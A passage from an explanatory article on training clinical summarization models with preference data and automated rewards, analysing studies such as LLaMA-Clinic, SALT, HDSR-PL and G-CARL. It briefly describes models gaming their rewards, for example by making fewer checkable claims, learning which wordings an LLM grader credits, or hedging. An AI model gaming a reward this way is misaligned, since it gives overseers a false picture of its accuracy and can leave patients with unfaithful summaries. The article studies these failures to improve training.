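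| β | How often the fully trained model writes Summary A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

A β of 0.1 is a common choice. These percentages show how a slight majority preference among raters can lead the model to write the preferred kind of summary almost every time. The drift penalty does little to prevent this, because the starting model already writes summaries like A and doesn't have to drift far to write more of them. The percentages aren't a forecast, since real training stops short of the best solution and involves many possible summaries.

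Now suppose the clinicians have the record open and 80% prefer Summary B. The reward difference becomes ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39 in B's favour, and training makes the model more likely to include the nodule and the apixaban stop. It also makes the model more likely to add "repeat CT in 3 months", the line that nobody at the hospital wrote, because the clinicians chose between whole summaries and didn't mark which sentences they preferred.

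### Direct preference optimization

Training a reward model and then running PPO is complicated and takes a lot of computing power. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same preference pairs but needs no separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the best solution to the RLHF objective has a known form:

π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is a constant for each record that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

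*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

The preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same record, so the *Z* terms cancel. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)])

At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred summary gains probability relative to the rejected one. It depends only on this relative change, so it can fall even while both summaries become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops by a larger factor.

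DPO is simpler than RLHF with a reward model, but it learns the same thing from bad comparisons. When 60% of comparisons favor Summary A, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly the proportions in the table above. Many researchers also call DPO on human preferences "RLHF", so readers have to check which method a study used.

### Designing the comparison

These formulas work with any set of preferences, so what the model learns depends on how the developer collects them.

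It matters who compares the summaries, because hospital specialists and general practitioners look for different things in a discharge summary. A model trained only on specialists' choices may write summaries that suit specialists rather than the general practitioners who will read them. General practitioners, however, can't tell whether a summary is complete unless they know what happened in hospital. It makes sense for clinicians with access to the record to judge whether it supports the summary and what the summary omits, and for the intended readers to judge length, order and clarity.

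Reading the record is slow when a hospital stay fills hundreds of sentences, so developers may be tempted to have raters work without it. A faster option is to give raters a list of the important source facts, each graded and supported by a quotation, like the lists that omission checkers produce. Raters would still miss anything left off the list, but they would at least see that the nodule and the stopping of apixaban belong in the summary.

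Developers also have to choose between one overall verdict and several separate ones. Summaries A and B show how much an overall verdict can hide:

| Question for the rater | Better summary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which has fewer unsupported claims? | A | B adds a repeat CT that nobody planned |
| Which leaves out fewer critical facts? | B | A omits the nodule and the apixaban stop |
| Which meets more guideline items? | B | A lacks a medication change and a finding that needs follow-up |
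| Which is quicker to read? | A | It is shorter |

A rater who gives one verdict has to weigh these answers privately, and another rater may weigh them differently. With separate verdicts, the developer can fit a reward for each question and combine them openly:

*r* = *w*₁ *r*(support) + *w*₂ *r*(omission) + *w*₃ *r*(guideline items)

The weights *w*₁ to *w*₃ state how much each quality matters, and clinicians can debate them.

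Dua and colleagues found that which of two summaries a judge prefers often depends on the question asked. They had a language model compare summaries by Llama 3.3 and Med42 for 200 hospital admissions, with the models' names hidden. On omissions of facts that the notes supported, the judge preferred Med42 in 98 admissions and Llama in 48, with 54 ties. Neither model clearly won on overall quality. In 135 admissions the judge picked a winner on both omissions and additions of supported facts, and in 102 of those (76%) the winners differed. No clinicians took part, and LLM judges are poor at noticing omissions, so the 76% figure may not hold for doctors.

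In several evaluations, clinicians already answer separate questions about a summary. For *Clinical Text Summarization*, physicians scored correctness, completeness and conciseness separately. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, write in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* that experts' judgements vary and that structured polling or checklists may help when researchers ask for preferences.

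Developers also need a rule for handling ties. Experts in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* could rate two summaries as equal, and did so in 22% of comparisons of factuality. If a study forbids ties, raters have to choose between equally factual summaries on some other basis, perhaps style, and the model learns that preference instead. The developer can drop tied pairs or count each tie as half a win for each summary, which pulls the two summaries' rewards closer together.

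Disagreement between raters can be handled with a version of the loss that keeps the split:

L = −*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*d*)

Here *p* is the share of raters who prefer A, and *d* is A's reward minus B's. When six out of ten raters prefer A, the loss is lowest at *d* = 0.41. If the developer takes a majority vote first, *p* becomes 1, as if all ten had agreed, and the loss keeps falling as *d* grows.

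Averaging the ratings is still wrong when raters disagree about a critical fact. If one of three raters notices that the summary omits the apixaban stop, the other two have probably overlooked it. Showing them the relevant line of the record and asking again would be better.

### LLaMA-Clinic

In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, to write two parts of an outpatient note from a consultation transcript: the patient's account, and the assessment and plan. They called the result LLaMA-Clinic.

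| Stage | Material | What the model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Hospital courses from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries | Predicting the next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Half of 1,358 consultations, 1,291 of them synthetic | Notes written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| AI feedback: three rounds of DPO | The other half | Pairs in which Gemini's note always beat the model's own |
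| Human feedback: two rounds of DPO | 147 consultations from ACI-Bench | Physicians' choices among the model's own drafts |

The researchers tracked the first three stages with ROUGE-1, using Gemini's notes as the reference. For the assessment and plan, the original chat version of LLaMA-2 scored 0.45. Its score dropped to 0.12 after continued pretraining, which made it write in the style of discharge summaries and follow instructions less well. The score rose to 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.52 after AI feedback. A version that skipped the continued pretraining reached 0.49, so the stage that used the most computing time contributed little.

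DPO was often unstable. In one early run, a smaller model's score for the patient's account fell from 0.49 to 0.06 between two rounds. Within half a pass through the training data, the models could perfectly tell preferred notes from rejected ones, which suggested they might be memorizing the pairs. The researchers eventually cut the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, to a quarter of its original value.

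For the human stage, the model wrote three drafts of each section. Three internal medicine physicians picked the best and worst drafts based on readiness for clinical use, correctness and adherence to the agreed format. They also made small corrections to the best draft, such as fixing a wrong fact. Each round covered 294 prompts (two sections for each of 147 consultations), far fewer than the Reddit collection. The physicians' work still took more time than any other stage, and the researchers stopped after two rounds. The physicians complained most often about wrong or invented information in the first drafts. Two of the three noticed fewer hallucinations after one round of DPO.

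Three other physicians then rated notes for 40 held-out consultations. They read each conversation in full and scored three notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which source each came from. One note came from LLaMA-Clinic, one from Gemini, and one from the physicians who had supplied the preferences.

- In 90.4% of the individual evaluations, LLaMA-Clinic's notes were "acceptable" or better for accuracy, completeness and real-world readiness.
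- For the assessment and plan, LLaMA-Clinic scored 0.1 points higher than the physicians on readiness. Wang and colleagues give the scores as 4.2 and 4.1 in the abstract and as 4.1 and 4.0 in the results.
- LLaMA-Clinic scored slightly below the physicians on accuracy.
- Gemini had the highest average on all three criteria.

The researchers ran no significance tests on these ratings, and a difference of 0.1 on 40 consultations could easily be chance. The result does show that a fairly small model, which a hospital can run on its own computers, can write notes that physicians find about as good as their colleagues'. But nobody rated the notes the model wrote just before it was trained on the physicians' preferences, so its improvement over the original LLaMA-2 may have come mostly from imitating Gemini rather than from the preferences.

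Higher readiness combined with lower accuracy points to a risk in preference training. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may tolerate small factual errors in a note that needs less editing. If clinicians apply the same standard when they compare drafts, the model will learn to write convenient notes that are somewhat less accurate.

### Agreeing on a format first

Wang and colleagues first used the original ACI-Bench notes as examples of good writing. The notes varied a great deal. Some were very short, and others had headings that doctors don't normally use. The researchers and their physician colleagues therefore agreed on a "best practice" format and had Gemini write new notes in it. They recommend that healthcare providers set the format themselves rather than leave the choice to a model.

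Using the same format for every draft is especially useful in preference training. If one rater likes problem lists and another likes paragraphs, some of their judgments will reflect layout rather than content. When the format is the same, clinicians can use the few comparisons they have time for to judge missing facts and unsupported claims.

Scores rose after the format changed, but the researchers had also changed the reference notes and shortened the training, so the effect of the format alone is unknown. The format came from internists at one organization, and they warn that it may not suit a specialty such as orthopaedics. A hospital with a documentation guideline could start from that guideline instead.

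### Learning from edits

Clinicians who use AI drafts already correct them, so a hospital can collect edits without giving them extra work. An edit also gives more detail than a preference between summaries, because it shows which words were wrong.

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) draws on edits to 215 drafted notes from 10 physicians who used Abridge's software. In one example, a patient had said the chest pain was gone, but the model wrote "chest pain", and the editor changed it to "Denies chest pain." In another, the model wrote "Fish oil." and the editor added the dose. On average, the edits changed only about 6% of the tokens.

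Their method, sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT), lines up the draft with the edited version and sorts the tokens into those the editor kept, added and deleted. The training loss is

L = −*w*₁ Σ log *p*(kept) − *w*₂ Σ log *p*(added) − *w*₃ Σ log(1 − *p*(deleted))

Each *p* is the probability that the model gives to a token in its context, and the weights set how much each group counts. The first two terms make kept and added words more likely, and the third makes deleted words less likely. If a doctor changes "Continue apixaban" to "Stop apixaban", the model learns to avoid "Continue" and write "Stop" before "apixaban", which the doctor kept. With positive weights, the equation as printed in the article would penalize the added words, contrary to the explanation beside it, so anyone who implements the method should check the signs.

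The researchers trained on 70 of the notes and tested on others. ROUGE-1 appears here on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Further training | Edited notes | The model's original kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not comparable | 36.07 |
| On the edited text only | 57.77 | 34.27 |
| SALT | 58.39 | 34.79 |
| SALT, with older examples mixed in | 60.43 | 36.26 |

Learning from the deleted words helped by only 0.6 points. Mixing in older examples helped more. Without them, the model got worse on the data it was first trained on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

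SALT also did better than DPO in a test with GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. Its ROUGE-1 score was 39.4, against 37.9 for the better of two DPO settings. Yao and colleagues think this is because a draft and its edited version share most of their words, but DPO treats the whole draft as rejected, including the 94% that the editor left alone.

GPT-4 ranked the outputs for 500 examples, and two medical students ranked them for 25. Both favoured versions of SALT, but nobody counted unsupported claims or omissions.

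Edits have two weaknesses as training data. First, the researchers couldn't tell whether an editor had corrected an error or changed the wording to suit personal taste. A model should learn corrections from everyone, but it should learn a user's taste only for that user. Second, editors miss errors and omissions. If a busy doctor tidies the language of Summary A but forgets the nodule, SALT still treats every word the doctor kept as approved and trains the model as if the summary were nearly perfect.

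### Edits written by a model

Privacy rules make real clinical edits hard to share. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SYNFAC-EDIT*, therefore had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the part of the expert editor. They made preference pairs from discharge instructions in MIMIC-III in two ways:

- GPT made a clinician's text worse by adding false details or removing important ones. The clinician's text was the preferred one.
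- GPT tried to improve a text that a small model had written. GPT's version was the preferred one.

The researchers then had a doctor and two medical students check a sample of ten. The reviewers preferred the deliberately damaged text only 7% of the time, so most of those pairs matched their preferences. But they preferred GPT-4's "improved" text only 27% of the time, so most of the pairs that used it taught the model the opposite of what these reviewers wanted.

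The reviewers judged that 72% of GPT-4's instructions to remove information did real harm to the text, compared with 35% of its instructions to add information. Mishra and colleagues call both kinds of damage hallucination, but by the usual definitions, many of the pairs trained the models not to omit information.

The researchers trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion) on the pairs, using both DPO and SALT. Two medical students compared 50 outputs with those of the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone. They looked for missing or incorrect information that could lead to errors in treatment after discharge, and they couldn't declare a tie.

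| Model | Method | Wins with GPT-3.5's damaged texts | Wins with GPT-4's damaged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | DPO | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-2 | SALT | 44% | 72% |
| Llama 2 | DPO | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 2 | SALT | 56% | 74% |

With 50 summaries, a 60% win rate is compatible with no real difference, but 74% and 78% are not. GPT-4's edits worked better than GPT-3.5's, especially with SALT. GPT-3.5 tended to rewrite whole sentences, which made it hard to line up the original and edited summaries. GPT-4 made smaller changes.

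GPT-2 also improved when it trained on GPT's "improved" texts, even though the reviewers had usually preferred the originals. Llama 2 became clearly worse than its fine-tuned version. The researchers suspect that corrections to a small model's mistakes were too simple to help a larger one. The wrongly ordered pairs may also have done more damage to a model that already wrote fairly well.

SALT and SYNFAC-EDIT are early work, with models far weaker than today's and very little human evaluation. They give good reason to think that marking which words are wrong is more informative than rejecting a whole summary, but a hospital can't use their results to estimate how much a current model would gain from this kind of training.

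### Later studies with fewer clinicians

Much of the later work keeps the training methods but replaces the clinicians. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained two open models to condense synthetic discharge notes into two or three sentences. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 scored 4.11 before training, 4.21 after supervised fine-tuning and 4.34 after DPO. Mistral scored 3.93, 3.98 and 4.08 at the same stages. The gains from DPO were small but statistically significant. However, GPT-4 both wrote all the preferred summaries and graded the results, while the older Llama 2 wrote all the rejected summaries. The models may simply have learned to write more like GPT-4.

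Radiology has followed the same trend. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) reviews training methods for radiology models. Its RLHF example uses a language model to judge chest X-ray reports. Its DPO example has the narrower aim of training a model not to invent comparisons with earlier scans, an error that is easy to define and to show in paired examples.

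Other developers build preferences from automatic error detectors, as Seethakantha and colleagues do, or reward a summary when it helps a second model predict what happens to the patient, as in *RASPER* (2026). These signals are inexpensive but have their own weaknesses. For instance, Liu and colleagues warn that preferring summaries with fewer detected errors can teach a model to make fewer checkable claims.

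### A nursing study that needs care

In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, a study of heart-failure nursing notes, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral with DPO on 21,210 preference pairs. Clinical experts' ratings out of 100 rose from 65.2 to 79.6 for accuracy and from 62.8 to 77.3 for completeness. Because of the study's design, these gains are much weaker evidence for training on experts' preferences than they first appear.

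The task was to rewrite one nursing note in clear, professional language. The model didn't have to search a long record or decide what to leave out, so its completeness score has little bearing on discharge summaries.

The researchers ranked the texts by origin instead of having experts compare them. They placed GPT's version of each note above Mistral's, and Mistral's above the nurse's original, so the nurse's note lost every comparison even though it was the only source for the facts. In the abstract, they describe GPT's texts as expert-verified, but in the limitations they write that they generated the pairs without validation by human experts.

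In one of their examples, a nurse recorded that staff had lowered a ventilator's oxygen to 50% and its inspiratory pressure, the pressure that pushes air into the lungs, to 22. The trained model wrote that the oxygen had gone "from 60% to 50%" and the pressure from 12 to 7.5. The note contains no earlier oxygen level, and 7.5 was a different ventilator setting. In the table with this example, the model's version has an accuracy score of 79.6 and the nurse's note has 60, so the raters weren't scoring agreement with the source.

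The study therefore shows that DPO can make a small model write more like GPT, but it is not evidence that training on nurses' or doctors' preferences makes summaries more faithful.

### Preference training and guideline adherence

Training on clinicians' preferences might bring summaries closer to a guideline, because clinicians know what a document should contain. Searches of arXiv, a public archive of research papers, for work from 2025 onwards found no study that scored clinical summaries from models trained on these preferences against the items of a guideline, though medical journals may contain one.

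The closest results are about format. Fan and colleagues had experts rate "structural clarity", which covers how well notes follow documentation formats. The score rose from 83.7 to 89.7 after DPO, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). The physicians who trained LLaMA-Clinic considered adherence to the agreed format when they chose between drafts, but the physicians who rated the final notes didn't score it.

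There is thus no direct evidence that RLHF or DPO on clinicians' preferences improves or harms guideline adherence. A fairly inexpensive study could settle this by having the same model summarize the same records before and after preference training, scoring both sets of summaries on every applicable requirement, and counting failures on critical items separately.

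## Training on automated checks

In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) made a model's radiology impressions more accurate by rewarding it for reporting the same findings as the radiologist's own impression. A program could check whether the findings matched without a clinician.

The main reason to use such a program is that it costs less than physician review, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every draft the model writes during training. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained a model to write visit notes, it wrote about 7,200 drafts, three for each of about 800 consultations in each of three passes through the data. The physicians who trained LLaMA-Clinic compared far fewer drafts.

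An automatic check can score thousands of drafts by the same rule. But a model trained on those scores is also shaped by what the check misses. If the check can't detect that a summary left out a lung nodule, training doesn't reward the model for including it.

### Preference pairs from an error detector

Seethakantha and colleagues use an error detector in two ways. Their first method, hallucination detection-guided self-refinement (HDSR), corrects a draft before anyone reads it. The second, HDSR for preference learning (HDSR-PL), trains the model on these corrections so that its first drafts contain fewer errors:

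1. The model writes discharge instructions for a patient from the brief hospital course.
2. The detector marks passages that the hospital course may not support.
3. The model rewrites the draft with the hospital course and the marks in front of it. It removes or corrects unsupported passages and keeps any that turn out to be accurate.
4. The detector checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing or reaches a set limit.
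5. For HDSR-PL, the first draft and the final version become a preference pair, with the final version as the preferred one. The researchers then train the model on these pairs with DPO.

This is a summarization task, although the source is already a summary of the hospital stay. The researchers tried two detectors: MedCAT, which matches medical concepts, and a language model with a detailed prompt. Clinicians who did not know which version had written each summary then counted the errors. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

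| Version | Unsupported facts | Contradicted facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| HDSR with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| HDSR with the language model as detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| HDSR-PL with MedCAT | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The extra errors after supervised fine-tuning were all unsupported facts. Unsupported medications rose from 1 to 8 and unsupported conditions from 8 to 15, while contradicted facts barely changed. This suggests the model learned from the clinicians' texts to add unsupported details, but didn't get worse at reading the hospital course.

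HDSR-PL cut unsupported facts by two thirds but left contradicted facts at 8. This is surprising because revision with the same detector had reduced them to 1. The reason may be that a model can learn a general habit of not adding procedures or drugs, but can avoid a contradiction only by reading the particular record correctly. During revision it has a draft to compare with the record, whereas the trained model writes its summary without revising it. A hospital could train the model and also have it revise its drafts, but the researchers report no results for that combination.

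MedCAT's success is also surprising because nearly all its flags were false alarms when Hegselmann and colleagues tested it. False alarms probably do less harm here because the model can keep a flagged passage that the source supports. However, the researchers report only the best version of HDSR-PL, and if they chose it by these same counts, the gain is somewhat overstated. The benefit also varied between models, with errors falling from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B. A single clinician counted the errors for both.

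The clinicians did not count omissions, so a model could have scored zero by writing one vague sentence. Some evidence suggests that this didn't happen, since the clinicians' relevance ratings rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5 and the revision prompt included instructions to add missing procedures, medications and key test results. But the detector can only mark text that is already in the draft. It could flag "repeat CT in 3 months" in Summary B, and the resulting pair would teach the model not to write such lines. It would find nothing to flag in Summary A, so the draft would probably never reach the revision step and the model would learn nothing about the missing nodule.

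### A reward based on claims

Jhaveri and colleagues account for omissions in the reward. They also study summarization, but of consultation transcripts rather than hospital records. They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs neither preference pairs nor a separately trained reward model. Instead of training an extra network to estimate the expected reward, as PPO usually does, GRPO has the model write several outputs for the same input and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

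The training works as follows:

1. Before training starts, GPT-4o lists the claims in each transcript, and the researchers store the list.
2. Llama 3.1 8B writes three notes for a consultation.
3. GPT-4o splits each note into claims, then measures precision against the transcript and recall against the stored list.
4. Each note receives a reward of ten times its claim F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

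   reward = 10 × 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

5. Training changes the model to increase

   (1 ÷ *k*) Σ log π(*y*ⱼ | *x*) × (*r*ⱼ − *r̄*)

Here *k* is the number of notes in the group, *r*ⱼ is the reward for note *y*ⱼ, and *r̄* is the group's average reward. The difference *r*ⱼ − *r̄* is the note's advantage. Training makes notes with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

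Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) does for medical question answering. Three notes whose rewards differ only slightly then change the model about as much as three whose rewards differ greatly, whereas without the division they would change it less.

For the two summaries of the pneumonia patient, the rewards are:

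| | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 9 of 9 (100%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 8.57 |
| Summary B | 12 of 13 (92%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 9.60 |

A reward based only on precision would favour Summary A. Including recall reverses the ranking, so training would favour the summary that mentions the nodule and the discontinuation of apixaban.

What the model learns also depends on the third summary in the group:

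| Third summary | Its reward | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary B without the invented scan | 10.00 | −0.82 | +0.21 | +0.61 |
| "Admitted with pneumonia" and nothing else | 1.54 | +2.00 | +3.03 | −5.03 |

Training makes Summary A less likely when it is grouped with a perfect summary and more likely when it is grouped with a one-line summary, even though it has the same two dangerous omissions in both cases. Over many groups, the better summaries gain the most probability, but only if the model sometimes writes them. If none of the three drafts mentions the nodule, the omission lowers all three rewards by about the same amount, and subtracting the average removes most of its effect.

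*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports a related problem in models that gather clinical information over several turns. Reinforcement learning did not reliably fix rare omissions that the models had learned from biased training examples. A model that has learned from clinicians' summaries to skip incidental findings may therefore need examples that include those findings before GRPO can help.

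The reward also gives every claim the same weight. An otherwise perfect summary scores 9.57 whether it leaves out the nodule or a minor fact, and it scores nearly the same, 9.60, if it adds the invented scan instead.

### The reward gate

In some runs, Jhaveri and colleagues added a gate that set the reward to zero if a note's F1 was below 0.6. With the gate, the model reached an F1 of 0.780 after two passes through the data, about the same as the 0.782 it reached after three passes without the gate.

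The gate wouldn't protect patients from a summary like A, whose F1 of 0.857 is well above the threshold. It could also help Summary A slightly. In the group with the one-line summary, the gate lowers that summary's reward from 1.54 to 0, which raises Summary A's advantage from 2.00 to 2.51. If all three notes fall below 0.6, all get zero, and the model learns nothing from that consultation. A gate that gave no reward to any summary missing a critical fact would be more useful for safety, but it would need a list of facts graded by importance.

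Developers can also gate other qualities. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions from retrieved evidence, combines a gate with a separate reward for faithfulness. Accuracy was 74.6% without either and 75.1% when the faithfulness reward had a weight of 0.5. At a weight of 1.0, the model was even more faithful, but it began to hedge and accuracy fell to 74.1%. The differences in accuracy are small, but the hedging suggests that developers can weight faithfulness too heavily.

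### What the claim reward improved

Jhaveri and colleagues tested the model on held-out consultations from the training collection and on ACI-Bench, which it had not seen during training. The trained version in this table had no gate:

| Test set | Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training collection | Before GRPO | 0.844 | 0.646 |
| Training collection | After GRPO | 0.899 | 0.692 |
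| ACI-Bench | Before GRPO | 0.886 | 0.652 |
| ACI-Bench | After GRPO | 0.908 | 0.697 |

Both measures improved on both sets. On the training collection, the share of unsupported claims fell by about a third, from 15.6% to 10.1%. The share of source claims listed by GPT-4o that were missing from the notes fell by only about an eighth, from 35.4% to 30.8%. Many of the missing claims may not belong in a note, but the researchers didn't grade them by importance, so the results don't show how many mattered.

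The F1 formula doesn't explain why omissions improved less. When precision is higher than recall, a small gain in recall raises F1 more than an equal gain in precision, and at the model's starting scores it raised F1 about 1.7 times as much. Precision still rose slightly more (by 5.5 points, against 4.6), which suggests that training this model to stop adding claims was easier than training it to include more facts.

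The gains warrant caution because GPT-4o listed the source claims, extracted the claims from each note and supplied the reward, and the same procedure produced the test scores. If GPT-4o fails to list an allergy mentioned in a transcript, the model being trained gets no reward for including it, and the test doesn't penalize leaving it out. Some of the improvement may come from learning which claims GPT-4o tends to list and which wordings it tends to credit.

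The researchers also had GPT-5, but no clinicians, compare the notes from before and after training. GPT-5 more often chose the new notes for completeness and brevity. It rated the two about equally on factuality, although the abstract lists factuality among the gains. The prompt labelled the notes "Base" and "GRPO", which identified the ones from the trained model.

The summarizer's prompt may also have caused errors. It included instructions to write a complete note and to give "guideline-aligned decision support". The second instruction invites recommendations that nobody made in the consultation, which the reward then penalizes as unsupported.

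Applying this method to hospital records would require a more selective list of facts. If GPT-4o listed 50 facts from the pneumonia patient's record instead of the 12 relevant ones, Summary B would have a recall of 24% and an F1 of 0.38, while Summary A would have an F1 of 0.31. Both summaries would receive no reward with the gate, but removing it would let the model raise its reward by adding routine oxygen readings.

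### Other rewards for visit notes

*ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach by ranking facts by clinical importance. Its model summarizes Thai consultations. Before writing a note, the model lists the facts in the transcript, quotes evidence for each and assigns each a level of importance, with six levels from "diagnosis-impacting" to "irrelevant". GRPO training combines five rewards: for listing the right facts, assigning the right levels, following the note format, covering the facts and making only supported statements.

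The researchers trained a small open model, Gemma 4 E4B, only on synthetic consultations. In tests with LLM judges, it matched Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on supported statements and beat it by more than 10 points on completeness. The comparison favoured Gemma because its training, unlike Gemini's, had used the same two measures as rewards.

The reward for completeness counts all the reference facts equally, whatever their level, and the model earns a separate reward for labelling their importance correctly. The researchers also measure completeness on the top three levels alone. The decision to stop apixaban would be in the second level, "treatment-impacting". But a nodule unrelated to the pneumonia might be in the fourth, "follow-up-relevant", and this measure would then not count it.

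A simpler reward can also work. In *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Olev and Alumäe (2026) fine-tuned speech models on synthetic consultations, then applied DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with a reward for using the same medical terms as a reference note. This second stage raised the smaller model's F1 for medical terms from 0.496 to 0.547.

A model trained with such a reward could learn to list every plausible condition, although each term that isn't in the reference note lowers precision. To test whether this had happened, the organizers of the competition that the researchers had entered used an LLM judge to compare each claim with the transcript. The judge found only 0.25% of claims unsupported in the smaller model's notes and 0.08% in a larger model's, and the notes were about as long as those of other leading entries. But the judge assessed only the finished models,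 so it is unknown whether the reward raised or lowered the rate of unsupported claims. The reward also has the weaknesses of other concept matching, such as missing a dropped negation.

### A checklist for each patient

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models with both a list of claims, which treats a summary as a collection of facts, and a checklist, which can state what the reader needs. Their method, *G-CARL*, comes from the Chinese company Baidu. A patient uploads a medical report and asks a question, and the model explains the report in plain language rather than summarizing it.

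The reward has three parts. The first checks each claim in the answer against drug labels, textbooks and guidelines, and also checks that the claim is relevant to the report or the question. A claim is valid if it passes both tests. To discourage very short answers, the reward combines the share of valid claims with a coverage term:

coverage = valid claims ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1

*K* is the number of valid claims expected in a good answer to that question. The term counts claims regardless of which facts they contain, so one fact can substitute for another.

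The second part is a weighted checklist for each case. A language model drafts it, and clinicians correct it. Essential items have a weight of 4 or 5, important items 2 or 3, and optional items 1 or 2. "Pitfalls", such as ignoring the patient's main concern, deduct 1 or 2 points:

checklist reward = (weight of items met − weight of pitfalls) ÷ weight of all desirable items

The result can't go below zero. The third part rewards the model for following a set format when it reasons. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL:

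| Training | Claims supported | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 60.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 94.2% | 63.4% |
| Reward from an LLM judge's overall score | 95.9% | 65.5% |
| G-CARL | 96.6% | 72.2% |

The largest gain was in the share of checklist items met. Neither main part of the reward produced this gain alone, as the model met 64.1% of the items without the claim reward and 62.8% without the checklist. Three clinicians compared answers to 250 held-out questions without knowing which model had written them, and preferred G-CARL's.

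Supervised fine-tuning didn't make the claims less reliable here, unlike in the study of discharge instructions. But Xie and colleagues use a looser test of support, in which the verifier accepts a claim that agrees with general medical knowledge even if it finds no direct evidence. That is reasonable for an explanation, which has to go beyond the report, but in a discharge summary the verifier would probably accept "repeat CT in 3 months" even if the record didn't mention it.

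The checklist is easier to adapt. On the ten-item discharge checklist, Summary A fails two items, medication changes and findings that need follow-up. If those two items each have a weight of 5 and the other eight a weight of 2, the total is 26 and Summary A scores 16 ÷ 26, or 0.62, instead of the 0.8 it would get with equal weights. A hospital could also add a pitfall that deducts 2 points for stating a plan that isn't in the record. Summary B would then score 24 ÷ 26, or 0.92. Training would favour Summary B over Summary A, but would favour a version of Summary B without the invented scan even more.

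This still takes clinicians' time, because each of the 2,200 cases in G-CARL's training set has its own checklist for them to review. A hospital with a good documentation guideline could reuse most items for every patient, but someone would still have to identify the critical findings in each record. Overall quality also fell slightly when the researchers replaced the individual checklists with a single rubric.

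### Guidelines as training material

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on the text of clinical practice guidelines can lower its accuracy. Their models answer exam questions and diagnose patients from case descriptions rather than summarize documents. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5 9B to reproduce guideline text, its average accuracy on four tests fell from 53.3% to 48.5%, with a drop on every test. Predicting the next word of a guideline doesn't give a model practice at applying it to a patient. LLaMA-Clinic's developers had a similar setback when they continued training their model on raw discharge summaries.

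Shen and colleagues did better by turning the guidelines into small computer programs. A program for the Fleischner recommendation would take details of the nodule and the patient and return the three follow-up options if the recommendation applied. They made 2,793 programs from 841 guideline documents and ran them on invented patients to produce questions with known answers. They did supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, then used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Average accuracy rose to 58.9%.

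They also tried adding a reward from an LLM judge for whether the model's reasoning agreed with the guideline, but accuracy was only 56.2%. This is one experiment, but it suggests that developers should not assume that adding an LLM judge improves a reward that a program can already calculate exactly.

A program can still contain mistakes. The researchers found that one program, for collecting urine samples from children, could recommend two methods when the guideline called for only one. A reward based on this program would teach the model the same mistake. The model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. On guidelines it had not seen in training, it chose the right action in 68.3% of 300 cases, but two LLM judges accepted its reasoning in only about 59 to 60%.

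For summaries, programs like these could determine which requirements apply to a patient. The reward could then depend on whether the summary reports what the team did about each requirement, rather than on whether it contains the recommended action. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest adding guideline adherence to their claim reward, but they didn't test it.

### Summaries that help a model predict

*RASPER* describes a system that does summarize discharge notes, but for another model instead of a doctor. That model predicts whether the patient will return to hospital or which medicines they will receive at the next visit. The reward depends on how accurate the prediction is:

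reward = average of the five lowest earlier losses for this patient − current loss

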